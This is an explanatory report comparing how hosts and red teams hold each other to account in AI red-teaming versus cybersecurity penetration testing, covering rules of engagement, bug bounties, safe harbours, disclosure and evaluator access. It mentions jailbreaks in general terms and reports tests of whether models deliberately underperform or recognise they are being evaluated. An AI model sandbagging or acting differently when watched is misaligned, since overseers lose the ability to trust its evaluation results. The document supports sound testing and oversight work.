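# Accountability between hosts and red teams in AI red-teaming, compared with cybersecurity

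## What do a host and a red team owe each other?

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. The attackers are the red team, and the organisation whose system they attack is the host, which for an AI model is usually the company that developed it. Both sides take a risk. The host lets outsiders try to break something valuable, and the outsiders do things that, without permission, could be a crime or a breach of contract. Security professionals have spent decades working out what the two should promise each other, but AI developers started later. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI has used external red teams for its major models only since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Most of the promises that AI developers and testers now exchange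 are voluntary.

### From emulating an attacker to prompting a model

The term "red team" comes from American military simulations of the Cold War, in which red stood for the enemy and blue for the home side, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET). Security professionals borrowed it for exercises in which one group tries to break into a building or a computer network while another defends it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a red team in its glossary as people "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack". A group that breaks in without permission is therefore an intruder rather than a red team. Defenders learn from the exercise what a successful attack would do to them and which of their defences hold.

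NIST's *artificial intelligence red-teaming* entry is looser. It describes an organised search for an AI system's weaknesses, often carried out under controlled conditions and with the developer. It leaves out the adversary and the authorisation, and it doesn't require testers to work with the developer. The 2023 US executive order on AI used the same sentence and added a second, which Ahmad and colleagues quote. The added sentence stated that dedicated teams using adversarial methods do most of this work, and it included harmful or discriminatory outputs among the flaws they look for.

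At the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, thousands of attendees typed prompts to try to make eight large language models misbehave, for instance by confidently stating a wrong answer to a maths problem or giving away a fake credit card number. A prompt that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should refuse is called a jailbreak, and people can write one without breaking into a system or having access to the model's inner workings. CSET objected that this kind of testing is more like stress-testing software than cyber red-teaming, and that it ignores attackers who would steal the model itself or the data it can reach. Red-teaming in AI has thus come to cover more kinds of harm and include more people, but with a narrower technique.

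The ambiguity remains. Academics, officials and company staff at a workshop described in CSET (2025) mostly agreed that AI red-teaming uses adversarial methods, but said it had no best practices. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), staff at outsourcing firms said their work simulated an adversary, whereas a risk management expert compared red-teaming to content moderation done in advance.

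A cybersecurity red team and its host can usually agree on whether the team got into the system. In AI red-teaming, whether a chatbot's answer counts as a failure depends on what the developer meant the model to refuse, so the host and the red team need to settle that beforehand or they will argue about it afterwards. And because anyone with an account can write prompts, many people who red-team AI models have never been in contact with the host.

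### Who does the testing, and what binds them

A host and a red team are accountable to each other when each has stated duties, each can check whether the other has met them, and breaches have consequences. In cybersecurity, these duties start with the rules of engagement, a document that sets terms such as scope, methods and reporting. According to NIST's *Rules of Engagement (ROE)* entry, the parties establish this document before the test starts, and it gives the testers authority to carry out the activities it defines without asking for further permission.

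AI red-teaming does have something of this kind. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and 190 automated. Instructions for human testers frequently included rules about what not to do, whereas instructions for automated agents often told the agent that no ethical constraints applied to it. But an instruction sheet is one-sided. In the review, instructions varied along thirteen dimensions, nearly all of which concern what the tester does; payment is the main exception.

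What the host has promised in return depends a good deal on how the tester came to be there.

A contracted evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a model under an agreement with its developer, paid or unpaid. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under such an agreement in June 2026. OpenAI supplied the finished model, a version without guardrails and the raw text of the model's reasoning. METR signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's published account. METR (2026) describes an informal understanding that the review was only for confidential material, and reports that it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to take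 the evaluation for "robust formal oversight or accountability". That warning is fair by the definition above, because the duties exist and OpenAI can check whether METR meets its own, but the public has to trust an informal understanding about OpenAI's. The agreement still gave METR more than it had in the early tests of GPT-4 and Claude, when, according to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, the evaluators had neither a right nor a responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what they found.

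A bounty participant responds to an open or semi-open offer of money for finding flaws. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty into a standing private programme and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that defeats an entire preset biosafety challenge, from $25,000 to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those whom OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. In the April round, that agreement covered all prompts, completions, findings and communications (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). The participant therefore owes OpenAI confidentiality, and OpenAI owes the participant $50,000 for complete success and whatever it decides to pay for partial success. OpenAI's July announcement contains no promise about legal action and no date after which a participant may publish; any such terms would be in the agreement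 participants sign.

An uninvited tester is a researcher who tests a released system without any individual agreement with its developer. An example is someone who opens an ordinary account with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and tries to jailbreak Claude. Unless the developer has made a general promise to researchers, the two are bound only by the terms every user accepts. Under those terms Anthropic may warn the user or suspend or close the account, and the user may appeal, so the only consequand in this relationship falls on the tester. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. These figures don't separate researchers from other users, so they don't show how often testers lose their accounts.

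### The duties on each side

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) states most concisely what hosts and red teams should owe each other. It is a position paper, written mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, which argues that AI red-teaming is a specialised branch of cyber red-teaming and should adopt its habits. The duties are therefore recommendations drawn from cyber practice, and AI developers and testers have not collectively agreed to them.

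| Matter | What the host owes | What the red team owes |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Set out in the rules of engagement the scope, the goals, the attackers to imitate and the reports or demonstrations it wants | Contribute its experience to those rules, then follow them and put the host's goals first |
| Legal protection | Give reasonable protection to good-faith testing through bug bounties and research exemptions | Test in good faith and stay within the bounds |
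| Disclosure policy | Have a policy, and permit publication after a grace period | Report flaws in the way the policy lays down |
| Coordinated disclosure | Settle who is responsible for it; if the host is, follow the protocols; keep the red team informed | Follow the protocols if responsible; if not, consider asking how things stand |

**Scope.** When a host leaves the scope vague, the red team tends to test whatever is easiest. In AI, that is the model alone, without the software around it that a real attacker would also target. Sinha and colleagues relay a related complaint that jailbreak researchers celebrate extracting information they could have found with a web search. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) similarly argues that current exercises favour risks that are easy to measure, that regulators ask about or that have caused public controversy.

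A precise scope can also mislead, because whoever writes it partly decides what the test will find. Feffer and colleagues took five instruction templates from real exercises and rewrote them for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. An automated attacker then used each version to produce 100 attacks on each of five models, 22,500 attacks in all, with everything except the instructions held constant. Very general and very specific descriptions of the risk both led to more successful attacks than descriptions in between. Attacks also tended to succeed more often when the instructions included worked examples, and less often when they explicitly defined the harm. The attacker was a language model, so the size of the effect among human testers is unknown. But a host that wanted a reassuring result could get closer to one by editing the instructions, and a reader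 who never sees them could not tell.

A red team can go outside the agreed limits and damage something, or stay inside them and do as little as possible. To address the second problem, *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes payment and reputation schemes that reward thorough searching over minimal effort. It also suggests agreeing in advance on the team's size and expertise, the length of the engagement, how much internal code the testers see at the start and how complex the malware they deploy may be. As of July 2026, these were still suggestions for projects.

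Good-faith testing aims to find and report flaws and takes care to avoid harm. A legal safe harbour is a promise or rule that such testing, within stated limits, will not lead to legal action. A technical safe harbour is a promise that testers will not lose their accounts for it. The distinction matters more in AI than in most software, because a tester who isn't sued can still lose access to the model and be unable to continue testing.

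When a host withholds both, careful researchers are the most likely to stay away because they have the most to lose, while people with bad intentions carry on as before. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that AI companies were discouraging safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who exposed flaws. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounties for other organisations, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that hosts can adopt. An organisation that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, waive some restrictive terms of service and support the researcher if a third party brings a claim over authorised work.

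A tester who abuses this sort of protection loses it. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guidance gives research done for extortion as an example of bad faith, and tells researchers to ask before doing anything borderline. A red team that ignores such limits harms its own case and gives the host's lawyers a reason to refuse the next tester.

**Disclosure policy.** Without a policy, the tester has to guess whom to write to, how long to wait and whether publishing will bring a lawsuit. A host that has a policy but never allows publication faces no deadline to repair the flaw, and its customers don't know to demand a repair. A red team that publishes a working attack at once makes it available to everyone before the host can respond. Sinha and colleagues find that researchers often fail to follow standard disclosure practice for AI flaws.

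The grace period fits AI less well than ordinary software because it is based on the expectation of a repair. In software, a small change to the code is often enough, but many flaws in AI models have no known fix. Researchers have studied adversarial examples, images altered so that a classifier misreads them, for over a decade with little progress on a defence. Sinha and colleagues suggest that such flaws may need longer timelines and more parties in the conversation, which is sensible, though someone would still have to decide when the longer wait should end.

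**Coordinated disclosure.** Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishing after an agreed period. The policy in the previous row covers dealings between one tester and one host, but coordinated disclosure also involves everyone else who can act on the flaw, including rival developers whose products share it. The host and tester therefore have to decide which of them will notify the others. Otherwise, each may assume the other has done so.

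Sinha and colleagues describe a case in which researchers found a way to make a language model reveal parts of its training data and told OpenAI, which patched it. Google later released models with the same vulnerability. Sinha and colleagues think better coordination might have prevented this, though a company can receive a warning and release the model anyway. People also disagree about whether the existing channels for reporting software flaws should carry such warnings, and some researchers want separate centres for AI. Until that is settled, even a red team that accepts responsibility for coordination may not know where to send its report.

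### Bystanders and enforcement

The four rows cover only hosts and red teams, but a test can also harm a bystander, meaning a person or organisation that is neither. Examples are the owner of a server that an AI agent under test reaches by mistake, or a patient whose records turn up in a model's output. Sinha and colleagues say that rules of engagement should protect other stakeholders and prevent "incidental losses", but under their list of duties nobody has to warn a bystander, stop the test or pay for the damage. HackerOne's safe harbour is similarly limited. It applies only to systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls, and a host cannot authorise an attack on anyone else's systems.

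The other gap is enforcement. Sinha and colleagues write that the parties must hold each other responsible, but they attach no consequence to breaking any of the duties and name nobody to decide whether a party has broken one. Some of the duties would be hard to break anyway, because legal protection only has to be "reasonable" and a red team that is not in charge of coordination need only "consider" following up. HackerOne's guidance covers disputes over whether research was in good faith, and it refers both sides to common best practice in security research. Participants in CSET's workshop said that no such best practice existed for AI. *AI Security Priorities* does mention external accountability measures, but only "as needed" and only for the tests that need the highest assurance.

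## How does cyber red-teaming hold both sides to account?

In a contracted cyber test, the host and the red team settle most of their duties in writing before the attack begins. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, which Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) wrote for NIST, explains how. The guide is still in use. *Highly Adaptive Cybersecurity Services (HACS)*, a May 2025 template from GSA, the US government's purchasing agency, lists it among its references.

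A newer standard from CREST (2023), a body that accredits security-testing companies, sets minimum expectations for penetration tests. In these tests, testers try to break into a system using real attackers' methods. A red-team exercise usually also imitates a particular attacker, and often takes the defenders by surprise. CREST complains that buyers and sellers confuse the two terms, but the paperwork for both is much the same. *Pre-engagement Interactions*, a chapter of the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), has more practical detail, though CREST says nobody has maintained that standard since 2011.

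### Scope and permission

The host first states what it wants to learn, such as whether an outsider could alter its records or whether its own staff would notice an attack. Under CREST's standard, the testing company must then describe every part of the system through which an attacker might get in, even if the host wants to test only part of it. For a web application on a rented cloud server, that means the application, the infrastructure under it, the management layer, the hardware and the firmware. The host may still choose to test a single function, but it has been told what the test leaves out, and the testers have a record of what they described if an attacker later gets in by another route.

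The price of a test can distort its scope. PTES gives the example of a customer who pays $100,000 for a test of 100 internet addresses, or $1,000 each. At the same rate, a test of one business-critical application would earn the firm only $1,000 for far more work, which would give it a motive to do an incomplete job.

The scope also lists what the team must leave alone. NIST gives the example of a payroll database that the host considers too important to risk, and advises listing such systems by address and preferably also by name.

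The rules of engagement must explicitly authorise the attacks within this scope, because breaking into a computer usually violates the host's own policies and, without consent, may violate anti-hacking statutes. In NIST's template, at least the test team's leader and a senior manager of the host sign the document. The signatures protect the testers from an accusation of breaking in and make it hard for either side to claim later that it misunderstood the limits. For tests that involve entering buildings, NIST adds a signed form with contact details, which the testers can show to guards or police.

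There is less agreement on who pays if something breaks. PTES calls for the host to acknowledge that testing can make systems unstable and to agree not to hold the testers liable for crashes, while the testers promise due care. NIST suggests that outside testers accept some of the risk, and notes that they may be responsible for damage. Lawyers can settle the matter with an indemnity or a limit on liability. Either arrangement gives someone a reason to be careful, so what matters most is choosing one before the test.

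A host can only give permission for what it controls. According to NIST, if some of its systems are on another company's network, that company usually has to consent in writing too. PTES pays particular attention to cloud services, where several organisations' data may share one physical machine. It calls for the cloud company to agree to the test and name a security contact whom the testers can call if they find a flaw that affects other customers. PTES also describes an approval form that Amazon required before anyone scanned its cloud. Amazon has since replaced case-by-case approval for many ordinary tests with a standing policy, but customers still have to stay within the policy's limits. These consents mainly protect bystanders, but they also protect the testers from complaints by owners who hadn't agreed to the test.

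Testers should also check that every address on the host's list belongs to the host. A wrong entry could lead them into the computers of a hospital or a government agency.

### Contacts, stopping and records

During the attack, the two sides need to be able to reach each other. PTES recommends an emergency contact list of all the testers, their manager, two technical contacts at the host and one senior manager, with two ways to reach each person at any hour. If the test is unannounced, most of the host's defenders won't know about it, but someone has to, or the security staff may report a breach to outside authorities or wake the whole management at night.

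NIST's template requires criteria for stopping a test. One obvious criterion is damage caused by the test. Another is the discovery of traces of a real intruder, which the testers report, leaving the affected systems alone while the host responds. Often, only work on the systems involved has to stop. The rules should also state who may restart the test.

Testers keep a log of each command, with the time, the tool and the addresses of both machines. NIST points out that the host can use the log to tell the testers' actions from a real attacker's, and that the testers can use it to help answer an accusation that they caused a fault. Few other parts of the arrangement let each side check the other's account afterwards.

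### A worked example: testing a bank

Suppose Northmere, a fictional bank, hires a red team for three weeks to find out whether an outsider could reach customer accounts and start a payment. The rules of engagement might look like this.

| Clause | Rule for the Northmere test | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | The online banking site, the mobile banking servers and the gateway through which staff log in from home, each listed by name and address | Both sides |
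| Exclusions | The live payments system, the cash machines and the network of the company that processes card payments | Northmere's customers and the card processor |
| Outside consent | A signed agreement from the company that hosts the mobile banking servers | The hosting company, its other customers and the red team |
| Hours | 8 pm to 5 am, Monday to Thursday, with no attacks in the last three working days of the month | Customers who need the service |
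| Methods | Deceptive emails to staff, in wording that Northmere has approved; no flooding of servers to knock them offline; payments only between dummy accounts | Staff and customers |
| Contacts | Two people on each side, reachable at any hour | Both sides |
| Stop conditions | An outage, signs of a real intruder, contact with real customer data, or a call from Northmere | Northmere and its customers |
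| Liability | Northmere bears the cost of crashes from permitted attacks; the red team pays for damage from carelessness or from leaving the scope | Each side, against the other's mistakes |

At 11.40 one Tuesday night, a tester gets through the gateway and reaches a database that should contain only dummy accounts. It contains real customers. Under Northmere's rules, she does the following:

1. She stops, and neither opens nor copies any more records.
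2. She takes a screenshot of the database's structure and access permissions, after checking that no personal details are visible.
3. She phones Northmere's contact and enters the time, the machines and her last commands in the log.
4. She leaves that database alone until the person named in the rules gives written permission to continue. Her colleagues carry on with the other targets.
5. If any customer records have reached her computer, she tells Northmere, keeps them encrypted and deletes them when it asks. A Northmere employee confirms the deletion.

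The second step follows PTES, which compares it to proving that a vault door was open without taking any money. The screenshot is less striking than a spreadsheet of balances, but Northmere can repeat the attack from the log if it doubts the result. Customers benefit most from this rule, though they have signed nothing and probably don't know about the test.

PTES limits the host's control over testers. If testers find illegal material, such as images of child abuse, PTES tells them to inform the police first, then the host, and not to take direction from the host about it.

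### Report, repair and retest

NIST says that testers who gain administrator rights on a critical system should tell the host's named contact immediately rather than wait for the final report. The final report has to let the host understand the flaws and act on them. CREST's minimum contents include the goals, the scope and any restrictions, a timeline of the main activities, enough detail for the host to reproduce each flaw, a severity rating and advice on repair. The testing company formally signs off that it covered the agreed scope by its approved method, and it has to record anything that prevented it from doing so. This record keeps the host from presenting a shortened test as complete to anyone who reads the report.

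Sinha and colleagues describe reporting as a shared job, in which the red team demonstrates the flaw and makes a fair case for its severity, and the host works with the team on a remedy. A red team that exaggerates a flaw wastes the host's money, and one that plays it down to please the host leaves the host open to attack.

NIST recommends testing a fix on a copy of the system, getting approval from whoever controls changes to the live system, applying the fix and then verifying it. Testers can verify the fix properly only by repeating the original attack. Having the responsible staff sign a statement that they did the work is cheaper, but NIST warns that this is risky because nobody has checked the system itself.

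PTES advises putting a time limit on the retest because the host may not pay until all the work, including the retest, is finished. Without a limit, a host could delay payment by postponing the retest. The limit also gives the host a date by which to have its repairs ready.

In an ordinary commercial test, however, the host can read the report and fix nothing. The testers have usually promised confidentiality, so customers may never learn of the flaws. CREST says that many governments, regulators and insurers look for signs of reasonable care, which gives the host some reason to act. But a host can cite the test as a sign of care even if it hasn't fixed what the testers found.

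### Who vouches for the testers

Before a host lets outside testers attack its systems, it wants to know whether they are competent and honest. CREST has accredited testing companies since 2006 and had assessed more than 300 organisations by the end of 2021. Its assessors review a company's insurance, background checks, data handling and testing methods, and the company signs a code of conduct.

Individuals have to qualify as well. Everyone who scopes, carries out or signs off a test under the CREST standard must have signed a personal code of conduct within the past twelve months. The 2023 lists accept the same 17 qualifications for scoping and carrying out a test, some of them only in the UK. The list for signing off is shorter and requires a higher skill level, although an officer of the company may sign instead. CREST accepts an exam as proof that someone can carry out a test only if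 it includes a practical laboratory component.

If the work is poor, the host can complain to CREST, whose contact details must appear in the report. This gives the host an alternative to going to court, and gives the testing company a reason to do good work beyond pleasing one client. But the accredited companies pay CREST for membership, and the person who certifies that a test met the standard works for the company that performed it. CREST also concedes that no single body has the right to define or police penetration testing, so a host can hire a company outside the scheme, without its protections.

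### Tests that a regulator oversees

Financial regulators have gone further, because a successful attack on one large bank can harm many others. The Bank of England launched a testing scheme called CBEST in 2014. In 2018, the European Central Bank published TIBER-EU, a framework for "threat intelligence-based ethical red-teaming" that each EU country could choose to adopt. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required selected financial firms to undergo similar tests, which it calls threat-led penetration testing.

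All three begin with research into who would plausibly attack the firm and how. A red team then imitates those attackers against the firm's live systems. A small control team inside the firm knows about the test and can stop it, but the firm's defenders don't know.

| Scheme | Which firms take the test | How testers qualify | What the authority sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBEST | Firms that UK regulators select for their importance to the financial system | Accreditation for CBEST work through CREST | The test from scoping onwards, its results and the firm's repair plan |
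| TIBER-EU | Depends on how each country has adopted the framework | The firm checks their experience, references and insurance against the framework's requirements | A team at the authority follows the test and receives a summary and the repair plan |
| DORA | Firms that authorities select for their importance and risk, normally at least every three years | Proven expertise and good repute; certification or a formal code of conduct; independent assurance of how they manage risk; insurance that covers misconduct and negligence | The scope, for approval; then a summary of findings, the repair plan and proof that the test followed the rules |

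DORA addresses several weaknesses in an ordinary contract between host and red team. The authority must approve the scope, so a bank can't quietly exclude the systems it is most worried about. Under Article 30, the bank's contracts must oblige technology suppliers that support critical or important functions to take part in testing, so the red team doesn't depend on their goodwill. A firm may use its own staff as testers but must bring in outsiders for every third test, and the largest banks must always use outsiders.

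The repair plan also goes to the authority under DORA, which can question the bank about it. This is probably the most important difference from a commercial test, where nobody with power over the host reads the plan except the host itself. But the authority receives a summary of the findings rather than every technical detail, and the public normally sees neither, so the bank's customers have to trust the authority to follow up.

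### Promises to uninvited testers

Rules of engagement do not protect a researcher who finds a flaw without being hired to look for it. Companies had long wanted these researchers to report flaws, and Netscape was already paying for reports of bugs in its web browser in 1995. But a company could invite reports without promising not to sue the people who sent them.

In 2017 the researcher Kevin Finisterre reported to DJI, a Chinese drone maker, that it had left customer data exposed. DJI offered him $30,000 under its new bug bounty programme. He turned down the money and published his account because the terms didn't give him the legal protection he wanted and a letter from the company mentioned the US anti-hacking statute. DJI's handling of the case gave other researchers a reason not to report flaws to the company.

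Standard wording was only starting to appear at the time. In July 2017, before DJI announced its bounty, the US Department of Justice had published a framework for disclosure programmes. It suggested that organisations clearly describe authorised conduct and say they wouldn't pursue people for accidental, good-faith violations. In 2018, the file-storage company Dropbox rewrote its policy and invited others to copy it. That year, the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd and the legal scholar Amit Elazari also released a free template. In September 2020, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ordered civilian federal agencies to publish disclosure policies committing not to recommend or pursue legal action over good-faith research.

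The wording varies, but a full safe-harbour clause usually covers these points:

- The organisation treats research within the policy as authorised under anti-hacking law.
- It won't bring a claim for getting around technical protections, and it waives any terms of service that would forbid the research.
- It won't sue or report the researcher over an accidental violation made in good faith.
- If someone else takes legal action, it will make known that the researcher followed the policy.

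In return, the researcher stays within the listed systems, avoids harming users or viewing more of their data than necessary, and reports the flaw privately. The policy therefore serves as standing rules of engagement that anyone can accept by following them. It covers less than negotiated rules do, since it usually does not set a timetable for the test, provide an emergency contact who knows the test is happening, or settle who pays for an accident.

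Such a promise doesn't bind a supplier whose server the researcher also accessed. A prosecutor can also still bring a case, although the organisation's statement that it authorised the work would make a conviction harder. Testers with a signed contract can face the same problem.

### The Iowa courthouse

On 11 September 2019, Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn set off an alarm while testing security at the Dallas County Courthouse in Iowa. They worked for Coalfire Labs, a security company that the state's court administration had hired. When sheriff's deputies arrived, the two men showed their authorisation papers, and that seemed to settle the matter, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026). Then Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived and had them charged with burglary. KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020) reports that the authorities jailed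 the men, despite their authorisation papers, and set bail at $100,000.

The testers appear to have had the permission the standards call for. *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) states that the Iowa Judicial Branch had authorised physical tests at five locations. Briefly's *County pays $600,000 to pentesters it arrested for assessing courthouse security*, a short news summary, adds that the rules of engagement allowed the testers to pick locks as long as they did no significant damage.

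The dispute was over who had the right to give that permission. The Judicial Branch belongs to the state, but Leonard, the sheriff, is a county official, and he insisted that he controlled the courthouse and that only he could authorise such work. Security Today's *Security Testers Charged With Breaking Into Iowa Courthouses Cleared Of All Criminal* (2020) attributed the episode to miscommunication between local police and the Judicial Branch. Miscommunication explains why the test came as a surprise, but it only partly explains the arrest, because Leonard also denied that the state could approve the test without him.

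Prosecutors reduced the charges to misdemeanours and dropped them on 30 January 2020, though Leonard still maintained that the testers had acted illegally. De Mercurio and Wynn later sued the county and the sheriff, as Business Record's *Arrested security testers sue Dallas County, sheriff* reported. In January 2026, more than six years after the arrests, they announced a settlement, which Reason puts at $600,000. They say it confirms that their work was authorised from the start. But neither the settlement nor the decision to drop the charges is a court ruling on who may authorise a break-in at a county courthouse.

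The signed document did not keep the testers out of jail, but it gave them something to rely on afterwards. A second signature, from the county, might have prevented the arrest. Testers take the same precaution with cloud companies, and NIST's guide separately recommends recording in the plan any need to inform law enforcement. Warning the sheriff's office could have spoiled a test of how its deputies respond to an alarm. To avoid this, the county could have followed the example of control teams in financial testing, with one senior official knowing about the test and approving it without telling the deputies who answered the alarm.

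## What do AI developers and invited testers agree before testing starts?

An AI developer that invites outsiders to test a model before release first asks them to sign an agreement, much as a bank does with outside security testers. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) cover confidentiality and publication, but not scope, stop conditions or liability. The two sides settle practical matters, such as which version of the model to test, case by case and mostly in private. As of August 2025, no standard prescribed how to arrange such tests, according to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers.

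### From invitation to report

The developer first decides what it wants from the outside testers. They may check the developer's own tests, for example by repeating one in which the model fell just short of a dangerous level of skill. They may attack the model with their own methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks, such as knowledge of biological weapons. Testers who repeat a test need the exact prompts and scoring rules. The Frontier Model Forum suggests giving testers who attack the safeguards a model with representative safeguards in place, a list of known flaws and a clear account of what the model should refuse.

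The developer also chooses the testers. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* describes a process in which OpenAI's staff usually set the first testing priorities, because they know the model best, and outside experts then widen them. The priorities for GPT-4 included natural science and cybersecurity, while those for DALL-E 3 were misinformation and bias. OpenAI has also invited safety researchers to apply for access to unreleased models, as *Early access for safety testing* describes. Nobody accredits AI testers the way CREST accredits penetration testers, so each developer judges their competence itself.

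Developers don't always say which testers they chose. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI named the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as organisations it had worked with. Another company in the survey preferred not to name its testers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors. Readers who don't know who ran a test can't ask the testers whether the developer described it fairly.

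Excerpts from OpenAI's contract require testers to keep secret what they learn about the company, their own work product and the terms of the agreement. One excerpt lifts this duty after two years, except for trade secrets. As in METR's agreement, OpenAI also reviews and approves what testers publish. It offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some decline the money. It says that no payment depends on the results. The excerpts don't cover what happens if OpenAI withdraws access early or changes the model during a test. Because the terms are confidential, new testers can't easily find out what terms earlier ones got.

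The developer then provides a version of the model. By default, OpenAI provides one intended for release. If the test requires it, OpenAI may provide a "helpful-only" version, trained to answer any request, however harmful. For GPT-5, organisations testing cyber and biological risks tried the model both with and without its safeguards, and several other organisations could read its reasoning. An early version shows what the model can do while there is still time to change it, but later training may make the results obsolete. The released product has all its safeguards, but the public is already using it.

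The time developers allow for testing varies widely. According to OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the more than 100 people who tested GPT-4o in 45 languages could use successive versions for several months before release. More commonly, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, outside organisations use the public version or get a short period of early access that rarely starts more than a few weeks before launch.

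When testing ends, the testers hand over their findings. OpenAI usually asks red-teamers for each prompt and answer, the type of harm, a risk rating and the reasons for the rating. It publishes summaries of outside assessments in the system card, the document that accompanies a new model. In one case, it also published a response to its reviewers' recommendations. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain, OpenAI tried to retrain a copy to be as dangerous as possible and asked outsiders to review the method. It then published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. OpenAI did this voluntarily, whereas a bank must give its regulator a repair plan.

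### How much access is enough?

Developers who say they gave outside experts access could mean very different things. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels to make such statements comparable. Each level combines access to the model, information about it and time.

| Level | What testers can do with the model | What they are told | Time | Suggested use |
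|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send prompts and read the answers and reasoning; try earlier and helpful-only versions; switch safety filters on or off | The standing instructions given to the model, the topics in its training data, its safeguards and how well they perform, and the developer's assertions about its own tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
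| AL2, "grey-box" | Also retrain the model on their own data, change how it selects words and see the probability of each | Also how the developer ran its own tests, and the settings the model runs on | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3, "white-box" | Also inspect and alter the model's internal computations, and examine the safety filters directly | Also a detailed breakdown of the training data, and full reports and transcripts of internal tests | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, especially when release depends on the result |

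The 20 days come from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which treats that period as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week in 2025, so those tests did not meet even the lowest level for time. Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had given evaluators more than 20 business days. The months allowed for GPT-4o do not necessarily contradict this, because there individual experts tried successive drafts of the model, rather than an organisation running a planned set of tests on a nearly finished one.

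Evaluators have complained about all three kinds of limit. Charnock and colleagues, citing METR and government institutes, report that evaluators given three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones, and tend to find only obvious weaknesses. As for limits on information, OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, which is less useful than seeing those results. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worried that Claude Sonnet 4.5 might have scored well because it recognised the tests.

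A later Apollo test shows how much testers can learn from access to a model's reasoning. Apollo led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its release, to see whether it would deliberately do badly. The model answered correctly, which was reassuring. But Apollo could also read the model's reasoning, and in 52% of those runs it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment. It found none in the comparison runs. Apollo would have missed these signs if it had seen only the answers, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that they complicate the result.

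Developers have reasons to limit testers' access. Testers who can see word probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and design, a leaked list of weaknesses would help attackers, and supervising outsiders takes staff time. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends sharing only the minimum necessary information. Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries manage similar risks with accounts that expire automatically, on-site reading rooms and records of who opened which file. They think developers could offer AL2 now. Their case for AL3 is less certain because its benefits have so far appeared mainly in research on models whose internals are public.

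Security is hardly a reason to limit testing time, since a fourth week with the same access reveals few new secrets. The main drawback of a longer test is delay, during which the developer may change the model so much that the tested version no longer matches the released one. Short deadlines also make access and information less useful. An evaluator who gets a thousand pages on Monday and has to report on Friday will leave most of them unread.

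### What AI rules of engagement have to add

*Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, an essay published by the AI Research Center, keeps the structure of NIST's 2008 template and adds terms specific to AI.

The rules should identify the exact version of the model and the date of the test. They should also list the instructions, filters, tools and stored memory around the model, because a developer can change any of these while the product keeps its name. Whether the safeguards are on is particularly important. A test with them off measures what the model could do if they failed, which a host can't learn if it allows only tests with them on. But breaking the model with its safeguards off doesn't show that the product is unsafe, because only a test with them on measures what a user could get.

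The number of attempts and tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) allowed also affects the result. When UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested models on simulated computer networks, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. A host could therefore get a reassuring score by setting a low limit. OpenAI recommends that reports state the attempts, tokens, time and cost allowed, and describe the software around the model, which can also raise or lower the score. The host should also say whether testers may exceed its normal usage limits, because its systems might otherwise lock them out halfway through.

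The Northmere testers could prove their finding with a harmless screenshot, but a red team showing that a model gives usable instructions for a weapon may have to keep the instructions as proof. The rules should specify who may read them, where to store them and when to delete them. The essay suggests putting them in a restricted annex and giving everyone else a cleaned-up example. The rules also need to specify whether testers may continue after confirming a flaw, because the host may not learn how serious it is if they stop at the first sign of danger.

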